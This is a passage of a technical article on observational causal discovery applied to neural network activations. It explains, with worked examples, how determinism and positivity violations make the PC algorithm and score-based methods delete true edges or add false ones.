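# Determinism and positivity violations in observational causal discovery on neural network activations

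## What is observational causal discovery on activations, and what must it assume?

Observational causal discovery is the attempt to infer which variables affect which others from data collected without running an experiment. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists developed its methods for fields such as genomics and epidemiology, where experiments are often expensive or impossible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have begun to apply these methods to activations, the numbers that a network's units take while it processes ordinary inputs. They want to produce a diagram of which parts of the network affect which others.

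A neural network is an odd subject for causal discovery because anyone with the weights can already list every connection. But in most networks nearly everything connects to nearly everything. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out, intervening on single neurons finds a link to every neuron downstream and so only reproduces the architecture. The useful questions are narrower ones that the wiring diagram does not directly answer: which few connections matter for a particular task, and how learned concepts, which seldom match single neurons, depend on one another.

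### A network as a system of equations

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each input is 0 or 1, decided by its own coin flip, and the rest follows from three equations:

$$H_1 = \max(0,\ X_1 + X_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0,\ X_1 + X_2 - 1), \qquad Y = H_1 - 2H_2.$$

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Only four runs are possible:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $Y$ |
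|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A system like this is a structural causal model, the standard formal object in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It consists of variables that come from outside the system, a probability distribution over them, and, for each remaining variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) proves that every feedforward network (one in which signals only run forwards) has this form. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies the same idea to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and treats the graph of the computation as the causal graph.

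Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the general causal equation for a variable as $X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ and $U_i$ is that variable's own noise term, which covers chance and everything unmeasured. But hidden units in a network have no $U_i$. The input determines every activation, so the only randomness comes from which inputs are drawn (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, 2026).

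### Recording, intervening and the three levels of causal claim

Recording activations means running the network on many inputs and saving the units' values in a table like the one above, but with thousands of columns. Intervening means overriding one of the equations and letting the rest of the network run as usual. For example, $do(H_2 = 0)$ means "set $H_2$ to 0 whatever its inputs are". Researchers also replace a unit's equation with a different one, or use activation patching, which sets a unit to the value it took on another input.

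Observed and interventional averages can differ greatly, even here. The output averages 2/3 across the recorded runs with $H_2 = 0$ and is 0 in the run with $H_2 = 1$, so someone with only the recordings might conclude that switching $H_2$ on lowers the output by 2/3. Under $do(H_2 = 0)$, however, the output equals $H_1$, which averages 1 over the four inputs, and under $do(H_2 = 1)$ it averages −1. The real effect is therefore −2, three times the naive estimate. The naive estimate is too small because $H_2$ only comes on when $H_1$ is large, and $H_1$ raises the output while $H_2$ lowers it.

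Interventions can also cause problems by putting a network in states it never enters by itself. For example, setting $H_2$ to 0 on the input (1, 1) puts the hidden layer in the state (2, 0), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions on real networks also push activations away from their natural distribution, and they built examples where this activates pathways that are otherwise inactive. Some researchers therefore prefer recordings, which contain only states that the network enters by itself.

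Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's hierarchy of observational, interventional and counterfactual claims to set out what each kind of evidence can support. They argue that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

- Observations can show that some internal representation $h$ predicts refusal, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. This licenses the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not license the claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both.
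- Interventions compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the baseline. They license the claim that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak.
- Counterfactuals concern one particular run. Given a prompt that got past the model's refusals, which change to the activations would have made it refuse? An answer covers that run and does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

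In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as saying more than their methods support. They sorted the claims largely by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings.

An accurate recording of activations can still mislead about mechanism. Latent reasoning models do their intermediate steps in hidden states instead of written words. Earlier researchers saw a pattern resembling breadth-first search in the activations of one such model, Coconut, as it solved graph problems, and interpreted it as the way the model reasons. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model trained on the same curriculum but without the recurrent feedback that supposedly produced it. When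 they removed all of Coconut's latent steps at test time, its accuracy on the graph task fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

A network is a structural model of its own units, and once the input is known there is no hidden noise left to infer. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed therefore gives the exact counterfactual. For these units, Joshi and colleagues seem too strict in holding that ordinary activation patching lacks the structural model a counterfactual needs. Their caution has more force when the variables are concepts that a researcher has read into the activations, since nobody has the equations for those concepts.

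Observational causal discovery tries to draw conclusions about interventions from observational data. The causal hierarchy implies that observations alone cannot support such conclusions, so the methods also rely on assumptions.

### The assumptions

A **causal graph** draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. In the small network, arrows run from each input to each hidden unit and from each hidden unit to $Y$, but no arrow connects $H_1$ and $H_2$.

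**D-separation** is the rule for reading independences off such a graph. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) states it in terms of paths, which are chains of arrows followed in either direction. A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows point into it. Holding a set of variables $S$ fixed blocks a path if $S$ contains a non-collider on it, or if the path has a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in $S$. Two variables are d-separated given $S$ when $S$ blocks every path between them. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are d-separated when nothing is held fixed, because every path between them contains a collider. They are no longer d-separated when $H_1$ is held fixed. If $H_1 = 1$, exactly one input must be on, so $X_1$ determines $X_2$.

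Under the **Markov condition**, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. For instance, once $H_1$ and $H_2$ are known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $Y$. The condition therefore means that d-separation in the graph implies independence in the recordings.

**Faithfulness** is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. It lets us reason from the data back to the graph. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show how it can fail with three variables, where $X_2 := \alpha X_1 + U_2$ and $X_3 := \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + U_3$. The total influence of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is $\beta + \alpha\gamma$, and if the direct and indirect effects cancel, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent despite the arrow between them. The small network also violates faithfulness. Its output $Y$ is 1 in half the runs with $X_1 = 0$ and in half the runs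 with $X_1 = 1$, so $Y$ is independent of $X_1$ even though $X_1$ affects it. *Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* lists three discovery algorithms, arguably the most used, and notes that all of them assume faithfulness.

**Causal sufficiency** means that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. It fails if we record $H_1$ and $H_2$ but not the inputs, which make the two rise together even though neither affects the other.

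**Positivity** is a condition from the study of medical treatments. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the requirement that each treatment has a non-zero probability for every combination of background variables that occurs. Activations are continuous, so the requirement applies to their probability densities, as in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025). In the small network, $H_1 = 2$ always occurs with $H_2 = 1$, so no recording shows what the output would be at $H_1 = 2$ with $H_2$ off. Strictly, positivity is a condition for measuring the size of an effect, and the usual lists of assumptions for finding a causal graph leave it out. In practice, finding the graph requires something similar, because testing whether $H_2$ matters at a given value of $H_1$ requires data in which $H_2$ varies at that value.

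### Two ways to search for a graph

Constraint-based methods test for independences and look for a graph that implies the ones they find. The standard example is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. If the true graph is $X \rightarrow Z \leftarrow Y$ and $Z \rightarrow W$, the case that Glymour and colleagues use, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
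2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent outright. Here $X$–$Y$ goes.
3. For each pair still joined, test whether they become independent with one neighbour held fixed, then with two, and so on, and delete the edge if they do. $X$–$W$ and $Y$–$W$ go, because with $Z$ fixed neither $X$ nor $Y$ has any bearing on $W$.
4. Find triples $A$–$B$–$C$ in which $A$ and $C$ are not joined. If $B$ was not among the variables held fixed when the $A$–$C$ edge went, point both arrows into $B$. This gives $X \rightarrow Z \leftarrow Y$.
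5. Orient any remaining edge that would otherwise create a new collider. $Z$–$W$ becomes $Z \rightarrow W$.

The deletions rely on the theorem that, under the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, two variables share an edge exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. The algorithm cannot always determine as much of the graph as it does here. The chains $X \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$ and $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ and the fork $X \leftarrow Y \rightarrow Z$ all imply the same single independence, so no independence test can distinguish them. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and PC returns the class, with some edges left undirected. A related algorithm, FCI, does not assume causal sufficiency, but its output is less definite.

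Each deletion determines which tests come next, so errors can spread. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one incorrect test can affect the entire structure.

Score-based methods give every candidate graph a mark for how well it fits and keep the best. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$S(G \mid \mathbf{D}) = \log p(\mathbf{D} \mid G, \hat\theta) - \frac{k}{2} \log m,$$

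where $\mathbf{D}$ is the data, $\hat\theta$ the best-fitting parameters for graph $G$, $k$ their number and $m$ the number of observations. The second term penalises extra arrows that do not improve the fit by much. There are far too many graphs to score them all, so one well-known algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search, searches step by step through equivalence classes.

Newer score-based methods turn the search into a regression. They predict every variable as a weighted sum of the others, penalise non-zero weights, forbid cycles, and read the surviving weights as arrows:

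$$\min_A \ \lVert X - A^\top X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to no cycles.}$$

In a network, unlike in a hospital database, the order of computation fixes the direction of every possible arrow between layers, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones in the same forward pass. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in a method called CircuitLasso. Since the order already rules out cycles, the method only has to fit a set of ordinary sparse regressions. The paper's case for using recordings is mostly that they require less computation. Exact interventions need a separate run for each candidate edge, and the faster gradient-based approximations still need backward passes through the model, while CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per input to collect the activations.

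### What researchers record

In a transformer the natural place to look is the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Its individual coordinates and the neurons around it are poor variables for a causal graph, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore record the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock:

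$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues expanded the 768 coordinates at each layer of GPT-2, a small language model, into 32,768 features.

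Neither choice of variable gives causal sufficiency. The residual stream carries forward the output of every earlier layer, including layers left out of the graph. With SAE features, the part of $h$ that the reconstruction misses also affects later layers but belongs to no feature. Yin and colleagues say that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold at best approximately in a language model. Since activations are deterministic, the leftover term in their regression is the error from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear one, rather than noise. They therefore do not appeal to the theorems that would guarantee a correct graph. They offer CircuitLasso as a low-compute surrogate for finding the strongest dependencies, and warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects.

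Other researchers have been less careful about what the arrows in their graphs could mean. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained an SAE with 256 features on a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium and fitted an acyclic graph to the 64 most frequently active features. The SAE computes these features together from the same vector, so an arrow between two of them can't mean that the network computes one from the other. Any dependence the graph captures must come from the inputs and earlier layers, which the graph leaves out.

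### What unlimited data would settle

Inferring causes from recordings can fail because the quantity of interest is not identifiable or because it is estimated poorly, and more data fixes only the second problem. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the recordings, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Estimation means approximating that value from the available sample.

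Zivich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table of 246 people, some of whom took a treatment. In one subgroup all 15 people took it, so the table doesn't show how such people do without it. If people of this kind can never go untreated, the effect of treatment for them is not identifiable, and a larger sample will also contain no untreated people like them. If one in a hundred goes untreated, a group of 15 would contain no untreated people about 86% of the time, and adding a few thousand people to the sample would supply the missing cases. The table is the same in both situations, so distinguishing them requires outside knowledge.

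Estimating the graph from a finite sample is difficult. PC's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and Glymour and colleagues note that without stronger assumptions it comes with no finite-sample error probabilities and no confidence intervals for the graph. Conditional independence is also hard to test when the variables held fixed are continuous and numerous, as activations are. In their case study on GPT-2, Yin and colleagues had 8,551 sentences for 32,768 features per layer, so without the sparsity penalty the regression would have no unique solution. An interpretability researcher can collect more data more easily than an epidemiologist, since running the model on another million sentences takes only computing time. But the researcher still needs modelling assumptions to interpolate between observed values, because continuous activations almost never repeat exactly.

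Identification failures are worse because more data does not fix them. In the small network described earlier, a researcher might record $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$ over a billion runs. The hidden layer only ever takes the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with outputs 0, 1 and 0. The true equation $Y = H_1 - 2H_2$ fits these perfectly, but so does $Y = H_1(2 - H_1)$, in which $H_2$ has no arrow to the output. Another billion runs would only add copies of the same three states. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the two equations belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

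Assuming that the output is a linear function of the hidden units rules out every equation but the true one, so the effect of $H_2$ becomes identifiable from the same recordings. The conclusion is then only as good as the linearity assumption, which the researcher cannot check from the recordings. An intervention can distinguish the true network from its rival without this assumption. If the researcher runs the input (1, 1) once with $do(H_2 = 0)$, the true network outputs 2 and the rival outputs 0.

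## Why do independence tests fail in a network without noise?

The PC algorithm deletes the edge between two variables as soon as it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent. In a network without noise, a unit is constant once all of its inputs are fixed, so it is then independent of every other variable, including the units it drives. The test therefore finds an independence that the graph does not imply, and PC deletes a real edge.

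Casini and Baumgartner raised this problem in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* as an objection to using PC on deterministic systems. Glymour and Ramsey restate it in *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm* using three variables, where $A$ determines $B$ and $B$ causes $C$. At some point PC tests $B$ against $C$ with $A$ held fixed, finds no dependence, and so misses $B$'s effect on $C$. Glymour and Ramsey call the objection "entirely correct" but add that modified versions of PC can get round it under extra assumptions.

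### An example with three coins

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be independent fair coins that come up 0 or 1, and let

$$H = A \text{ AND } B, \qquad O = H \text{ OR } C.$$

The true graph has the arrows $A \rightarrow H$, $B \rightarrow H$, $H \rightarrow O$ and $C \rightarrow O$. When $H$ is 1, $O$ is always 1, so $P(O=1 \mid H=1) = 1$. When $H$ is 0, $O$ equals $C$, so $P(O=1 \mid H=0) = 1/2$. Because $H$ and $O$ have no common cause, interventions give the same probabilities, with $P(O=1 \mid do(H=1)) = 1$ and $P(O=1 \mid do(H=0)) = 1/2$. So $H$ has a large effect on $O$, and tabulating the two together shows the dependence.

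Now run PC with so much data that every test gives the right answer. It starts with all ten possible edges.

| Variables held fixed | Edges PC deletes | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $A$–$B$, $A$–$C$, $B$–$C$, $C$–$H$ | $A$–$H$, $B$–$H$, $A$–$O$, $B$–$O$, $C$–$O$, $H$–$O$ |
| One | $A$–$O$ and $B$–$O$ (with $H$ fixed) | $A$–$H$, $B$–$H$, $C$–$O$, $H$–$O$ |
| Two | $H$–$O$ (with $A$ and $B$ fixed) | $A$–$H$, $B$–$H$, $C$–$O$ |

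In the first round, PC removes the edges between independent variables. In the second round, $A$ and $B$ are each independent of $O$ given $H$, so PC removes their edges to $O$. This leaves exactly the four correct edges.

PC goes wrong in the third round. $H$ still has three neighbours, so PC tests $H$ against $O$ with the other two, $A$ and $B$, held fixed. $H$ is 1 whenever both coins are 1, and 0 otherwise. Once $A$ and $B$ are fixed, $H$ can't vary, so the test finds independence and PC deletes the edge between $H$ and $O$. PC's final graph is $A \rightarrow H \leftarrow B$, with a separate edge between $C$ and $O$.

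That output contradicts the data. If no path joined $H$ to $O$, the Markov condition would make them independent, but $O$ averages 1 when $H$ is on and 1/2 when $H$ is off. A researcher who checked the output against the raw table would notice the contradiction, but PC does not make this check.

Stopping after the second round would have kept the edge here, because fixing $H$ takes two variables, but sometimes one is enough. Suppose three units form a chain in which each copies the one before. Fixing any one of them fixes the other two, so a version of PC that deletes edges only at the end of each round would remove all three edges between them.

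The tests fail because $H$ and the pair of coins $\{A, B\}$ are interchangeable as explanations of $O$. Once either is known, the other adds no information about $O$. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues (2014) call this pattern "information equivalence" in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, a term they take from earlier work by Jan Lemeire and co-authors. The recordings lack positivity because they include no run with both coins on and $H$ off, which is the kind of run needed to tell the two explanations apart.

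### The two ways determinism breaks faithfulness

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, give the general rule, which they credit to Glymour. Write $S \mapsto X$ for "the variables in $S$ fix the value of $X$". Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $S$ in the data, although $S$ does not d-separate them in the graph. Determinism can produce this in exactly two ways:

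- $S \mapsto X$ or $S \mapsto Y$, so that one of the two variables under test is constant.
- $S \mapsto S'$ for some other set $S'$ that does d-separate $X$ and $Y$, so that fixing $S$ has the same effect as fixing $S'$.

The coin example is a case of a constant variable, with $S = \{A, B\}$ and $X = H$. Li and colleagues use four variables to illustrate the case of a substitute set. $V_1$ determines $V_2$, and $V_2$ affects both $V_3$ and $V_4$, which also have their own noise. According to the graph, only $V_2$ separates $V_3$ from $V_4$, but in the data $V_1$ separates them just as well because it determines $V_2$.

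A constant variable can make PC delete true edges. A substitute set can make it reverse arrows, because PC classifies $V_2$ as a collider or not based on which variable separated $V_3$ from $V_4$. If PC tried $V_1$ first, it would separate the pair without $V_2$ and then point both arrows into $V_2$, the reverse of their true direction. Plain PC seldom makes this mistake because it has usually deleted the edges already, but an algorithm that protects edges by ignoring every test in which one variable is constant could still make it. The lost edges matter more in a network, since the order of the layers already gives the direction of most arrows.

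*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists two sources of unfaithfulness besides determinism: cancelling paths and exclusive-or relations, in which an effect depends on whether exactly one of its causes is on. The output of the small network in the previous section is an exclusive-or, which is why it was independent of each input separately. Noise doesn't remove this independence. In the paper's version, each cause is still independent of the effect even though a biased coin randomly flips the output. So even if someone found a good source of noise inside networks, tests that take variables two at a time would still miss some arrows.

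### From coins to a trained network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that only the input to a network is random, so each layer's activations determine the next layer's. Mabrouk and colleagues, who wanted to reconstruct nuclear accidents from sensor readings linked by physical equations, observe that a graph loses faithfulness whenever a variable determined by others has an effect of its own. In a network, every hidden unit that has any effect meets this condition.

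Every deterministic chain of three variables violates faithfulness, whatever the functions along it. The usual defence of faithfulness is a theorem that violations have "measure zero". Two paths cancel only if their coefficients balance exactly, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of doing so. Casini and Baumgartner point out that this theorem assumes noisy relations. It therefore does not cover deterministic chains, where faithfulness fails even when no coefficients balance.

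The PC algorithm assumes that two variables share an edge exactly when no set of the others separates them. In a network without noise, the input determines every hidden unit. If the recording includes the input, it therefore separates every pair of hidden units, whether or not an arrow joins them, and the existence of a separating set is no evidence that an edge is missing. Anything that identifies the input, such as a column of prompt numbers, causes the same problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) works around a similar problem in data combined from several river systems. A river's label fixes its altitude, so a test that holds the label fixed can't detect any effect of altitude. The paper's method looks for effects of altitude before it brings in the label.

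Fixing only part of a layer already weakens the correlations that PC tests for. This matters because PC starts with small sets and may never fix a whole layer in a real network, where a unit can have thousands of inputs. Suppose $H$ is the sum of 100 independent inputs of equal size, and $O$ is $H$ plus an equal amount of variation from elsewhere. The correlation between $H$ and $O$ is 0.71 with no inputs fixed, 0.30 with 90 fixed, 0.10 with 99 fixed, and zero only when all 100 are fixed. Real activations are correlated with one another, so fixing fewer of them should weaken the correlation by the same amount.

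Small conditioning sets have the opposite problem, because two units in the same layer share nearly all their inputs and stay dependent until almost all of those inputs are fixed. If PC stops at small sets, it leaves edges between units that do not affect each other, but continuing to larger sets makes it delete real edges. In a densely connected network, there may be no stopping point that avoids both errors.

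Partial determinism is less harmful. In the coin example, $A = 0$ forces $H$ to be 0, but $A = 1$ allows either value, and conditioning on $A$ alone did not remove the edge from $H$ to $O$. Glymour and Ramsey simulated 1,000 cases of a four-variable system with such one-sided constraints (all bronze contains copper, but not everything containing copper is bronze), and PC recovered the graph perfectly. They tried only one set of probabilities and say that PC might do worse on other samples. Still, their result suggests that the serious problems come from conditioning sets that determine a unit's value on all or nearly all inputs.

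Treating each layer as one large variable does not help either, because the network is then a deterministic chain, and fixing the first layer makes all the later ones constant. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) favour this approach for data such as temperature maps in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, partly because near-deterministic relations among the components of a map can disrupt a component-by-component analysis.

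### What the tests and scores return

So far the tests have been ideal ones. Real tests are formulas applied to finite samples, and determinism makes different formulas fail differently.

For discrete variables a common choice is the $G^2$ test. Mabrouk and colleagues give it as

$$G^2(X, Y \mid Z) = 2 \sum_{x,y,z} N_{xyz} \ln \frac{N_{xyz} N_z}{N_{xz} N_{yz}},$$

where $N_{xyz}$ is the number of runs with that combination of values, and likewise for the other counts. A large total is evidence of dependence. If $Z$ fixes $X$, then every run with a given $z$ has the same $x$. Hence $N_{xz} = N_z$ and $N_{xyz} = N_{yz}$, the fraction is 1, and its logarithm is 0. The total is exactly 0 at any sample size, however strongly $Y$ depends on $X$. Truly independent variables almost always give a slightly positive total by chance, so an exact zero should make a researcher suspicious.

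For continuous variables the standard test uses the partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after a linear regression has removed what the fixed variables explain. It can be read off the inverse $\Omega$ of the covariance matrix:

$$\rho_{ij} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

If one variable is an exact linear combination of others, the covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse) and the partial correlation is 0/0. Transformers contain many such combinations. The residual stream after a layer equals the residual stream before it plus whatever the layer added, so a researcher who records all three gets a singular matrix. On a computer, rounding often leaves the matrix barely invertible, so the software returns a number that is a ratio of two rounding errors.

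A covariance matrix is also singular whenever there are fewer observations than variables, as in the GPT-2 study by Yin and colleagues. Using more input sentences would fix this, but the matrix would still be singular when one variable is an exact sum of others.

Li and colleagues ran PC with a partial-correlation test on five variables for 3,000 people from the US census: age, sex, occupation, annual income, and income multiplied by an adjustment factor that was the same for everyone. PC joined the two income variables to each other and to nothing else. Nobody knows the true graph, but it is hard to believe that income has no connection with age, sex or occupation. Each income variable determines the other, so when the test conditions on one, the other has no variation left to explain.

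Most units in a network are nonlinear functions of their inputs, and for these the partial correlation fails in another way. In the coin example, $H$ is 1/4 above its best linear prediction from $A$ and $B$ when the two coins agree and 1/4 below it when they differ. The test treats this error as noise. The partial correlation between $H$ and $O$ given $A$ and $B$ is about 0.28, so PC keeps the edge, and with unlimited data it recovers all four arrows.

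This success is a fluke. If we added a unit $K$ that is 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, PC would draw an edge between $H$ and $K$ however much data it had, even though neither affects the other. The linear prediction of $K$ is wrong on the same runs as that of $H$, with errors of the opposite sign and twice the size, so the partial correlation between $H$ and $K$ given $A$ and $B$ is −1. A linear test does not fully control for the inputs when the units are nonlinear, so it keeps some true edges that a perfect test would lose but also adds false ones.

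Score-based methods have the same problem. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of a variable given its proposed causes contains the term $-\tfrac{m}{2} \log \hat\sigma^2$, where $m$ is the number of observations and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance the causes leave unexplained. When the causes fully determine the variable, $\hat\sigma^2$ goes to zero and the score goes to infinity. With 1,000 observations, each tenfold drop in $\hat\sigma^2$ raises the score by about 1,150, while the Bayesian information criterion subtracts about 3.5 for each extra arrow. A tenfold drop that comes only from greater numerical precision therefore outweighs the penalty for over 300 extra arrows.

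A graph with the wrong causal direction can also get an infinite score. If $V_3 = V_1 + V_2$, then $V_1 = V_3 - V_2$ also holds exactly, so a graph in which $V_3$ causes $V_1$ gets the same score, unless the order of the layers rules it out.

In their DGES algorithm for deterministic data, Li and colleagues keep the score finite by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the logarithm. Even with a finite score, a greedy search can return the wrong causes. In one of their examples, $V_1$ is a function of $V_2$, $V_3$ and $V_4$, and the true causes of $V_6$ are $V_3$ and $V_4$. Greedy Equivalence Search may instead return $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_4$, because these three variables together can determine $V_3$.

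### Does anything inside a network supply noise?

If the trouble is a lack of noise, we might hope to find some. There are four plausible candidates.

**Sampling temperature.** A language model finishes each forward pass by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate step then draws one at random. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Because the draw happens after the last activation, it gives no hidden unit any noise of its own. The drawn token becomes part of the next input, so a higher temperature produces more varied inputs, but each input still fixes every activation. If the graph also includes the written tokens as variables, those variables do have independent noise, which could help someone studying how a model's written reasoning affects its answer.

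Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Developers normally switch it off after training, but leaving it on would provide the noise that the tests need. Suppose dropout sets $H$ to 0 in one run out of ten, regardless of the coins. Some runs with $A = B = 1$ would then have $H = 0$. $O$ would average 1/2 in those runs and 1 in the other runs with $A = B = 1$, so PC would keep the edge. But overriding a unit at random is an intervention, so the method would no longer be observational.

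Computers round activations to limited precision, but rounding is deterministic, so adding the same numbers in the same order gives the same result. Some hardware varies the order, which adds noise between runs of the same input, but this noise is far too small to be useful. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single rounding error is at most about one part in ten million. If the noise in $H$ is that small and $O$ varies by ordinary amounts for other reasons, the partial correlation between them is around $10^{-7}$. Detecting a correlation of size $\rho$ takes on the order of $1/\rho^2$ observations, so detecting this one would take about $10^{14}$ runs.

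**Unrecorded units** are the most important source of noise in practice, because nobody records every unit. If we leave $B$ out of the coin example, $A$ no longer determines $H$, the third round of tests never happens, and PC finds the edges $A$–$H$, $H$–$O$ and $C$–$O$, all of which are correct. The missing coin acts as the noise term $U_i$ in the standard causal equation.

The unrecorded unit $B$ can act as noise for $H$ only because it affects nothing else. If $B$ also fed a second recorded unit, that unit and $H$ would be correlated, and no recorded variable would separate them, so PC would draw a false edge between them. In a dense layer, nearly every unit feeds nearly every unit in the next layer. The recorded units therefore share most of the influences a researcher leaves out, whereas the theorems require independent noise for each unit.

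Casini and Baumgartner describe the same trade-off in physical mechanisms. Their example is an amplifier whose total gain is exactly the sum of the gains of its two transistors. Recording both transistors makes the total a deterministic function of the recorded variables, which breaks faithfulness. Leaving one out removes the determinism but tends to create a hidden common cause, which breaks causal sufficiency and usually the Markov condition. Switching to FCI would not help much, because in a network it would have to allow for hidden common causes almost everywhere and would probably leave the direction of most edges undetermined.

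### Near-violations in ordinary noisy data

Causal discovery has a reputation for being unreliable even when every variable has plenty of noise. That problem and the one in networks without noise are both called unfaithfulness, but they have different causes, and more data affects them differently.

Two paths can nearly cancel with positive probability, even if exact cancellation has probability zero. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) notes that near-violations of faithfulness can be common in practice. A test on a finite sample can't distinguish a tiny dependence from none. Researchers measure how serious this problem is with $\lambda$-strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph implies to appear as a partial correlation larger than some threshold $\lambda$. The smallest correlation that a test can detect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with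 the number of samples $n$, so detecting correlations half as large takes about four times as much data.

In what is probably the cleanest experiment on this, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (*Since Faithfulness Fails*, 2025) tested how well neural-network methods could recover a graph when everything except the sample size was in their favour. They generated 90 datasets from random five-variable graphs. Each variable was the output of a small random neural network applied to its causes, plus independent Gaussian noise. To score the graphs, they fitted a separate network for every variable with every possible set of causes, using the same architecture that had generated the data, and averaged over three repetitions. They scored every possible five-variable graph, so a wrong answer could not be the result of a poor search.

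Up to the usual equivalence class, the method recovered 6 of the 90 graphs with 80 samples, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500, and only 35 with 8,000. Even with 8,000 samples, it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. The datasets that needed all 8,000 samples had estimated thresholds below 0.05, while those solved with 20 samples had thresholds around 0.2, which fits the idea that weak dependences limit the method.

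For each of ten datasets, Olko and colleagues counted the graphs that scored significantly better than the true one. The average fell from 45.5 at 800 samples to 7.1 at 2,500 and 1.3 at 8,000. More data reduced these errors, but some datasets still had them at 8,000 samples.

Larger graphs are harder because they contain more dependences, any of which may be weak. Olko and colleagues found that, for random six-variable graphs with about one neighbour per variable, only about half of the distributions met a threshold of 0.03 and a fifth met 0.1. Earlier researchers had proved that, for linear models, this share falls exponentially as graphs grow. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) reports that PC does badly at finding even the undirected edges when there are many variables, and gives the same explanation. Olko and colleagues also tested four published neural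 methods on 10-variable graphs. More data did not consistently improve the results, and one of the better methods levelled off after about 800 samples.

They conclude that the field needs a paradigm shift. That seems a little strong for evidence from random functions on small random graphs, and they acknowledge that real systems may be easier. But the results are discouraging for applying such methods to thousands of features, even if those features had noise.

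These experiments provide little evidence about determinism itself, since all of Olko's variables had noise. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests how discovery methods for time series cope with broken assumptions, also leaves deterministic relations for future work. It creates unfaithful data by making two paths cancel to five degrees. A method that does well on such a benchmark could still fail on activations.

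More data also helps much less with determinism than with near-violations, which a large enough sample will eventually distinguish from zero. In the coin example, the dependence between $H$ and $O$ is exactly zero when $A$ and $B$ are fixed. With few runs, PC might even keep the edge between $H$ and $O$, because there is too little data to test with two variables fixed. As the sample grows, PC becomes certain to delete the edge.

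## Can causal discovery methods built for deterministic data work on a network?

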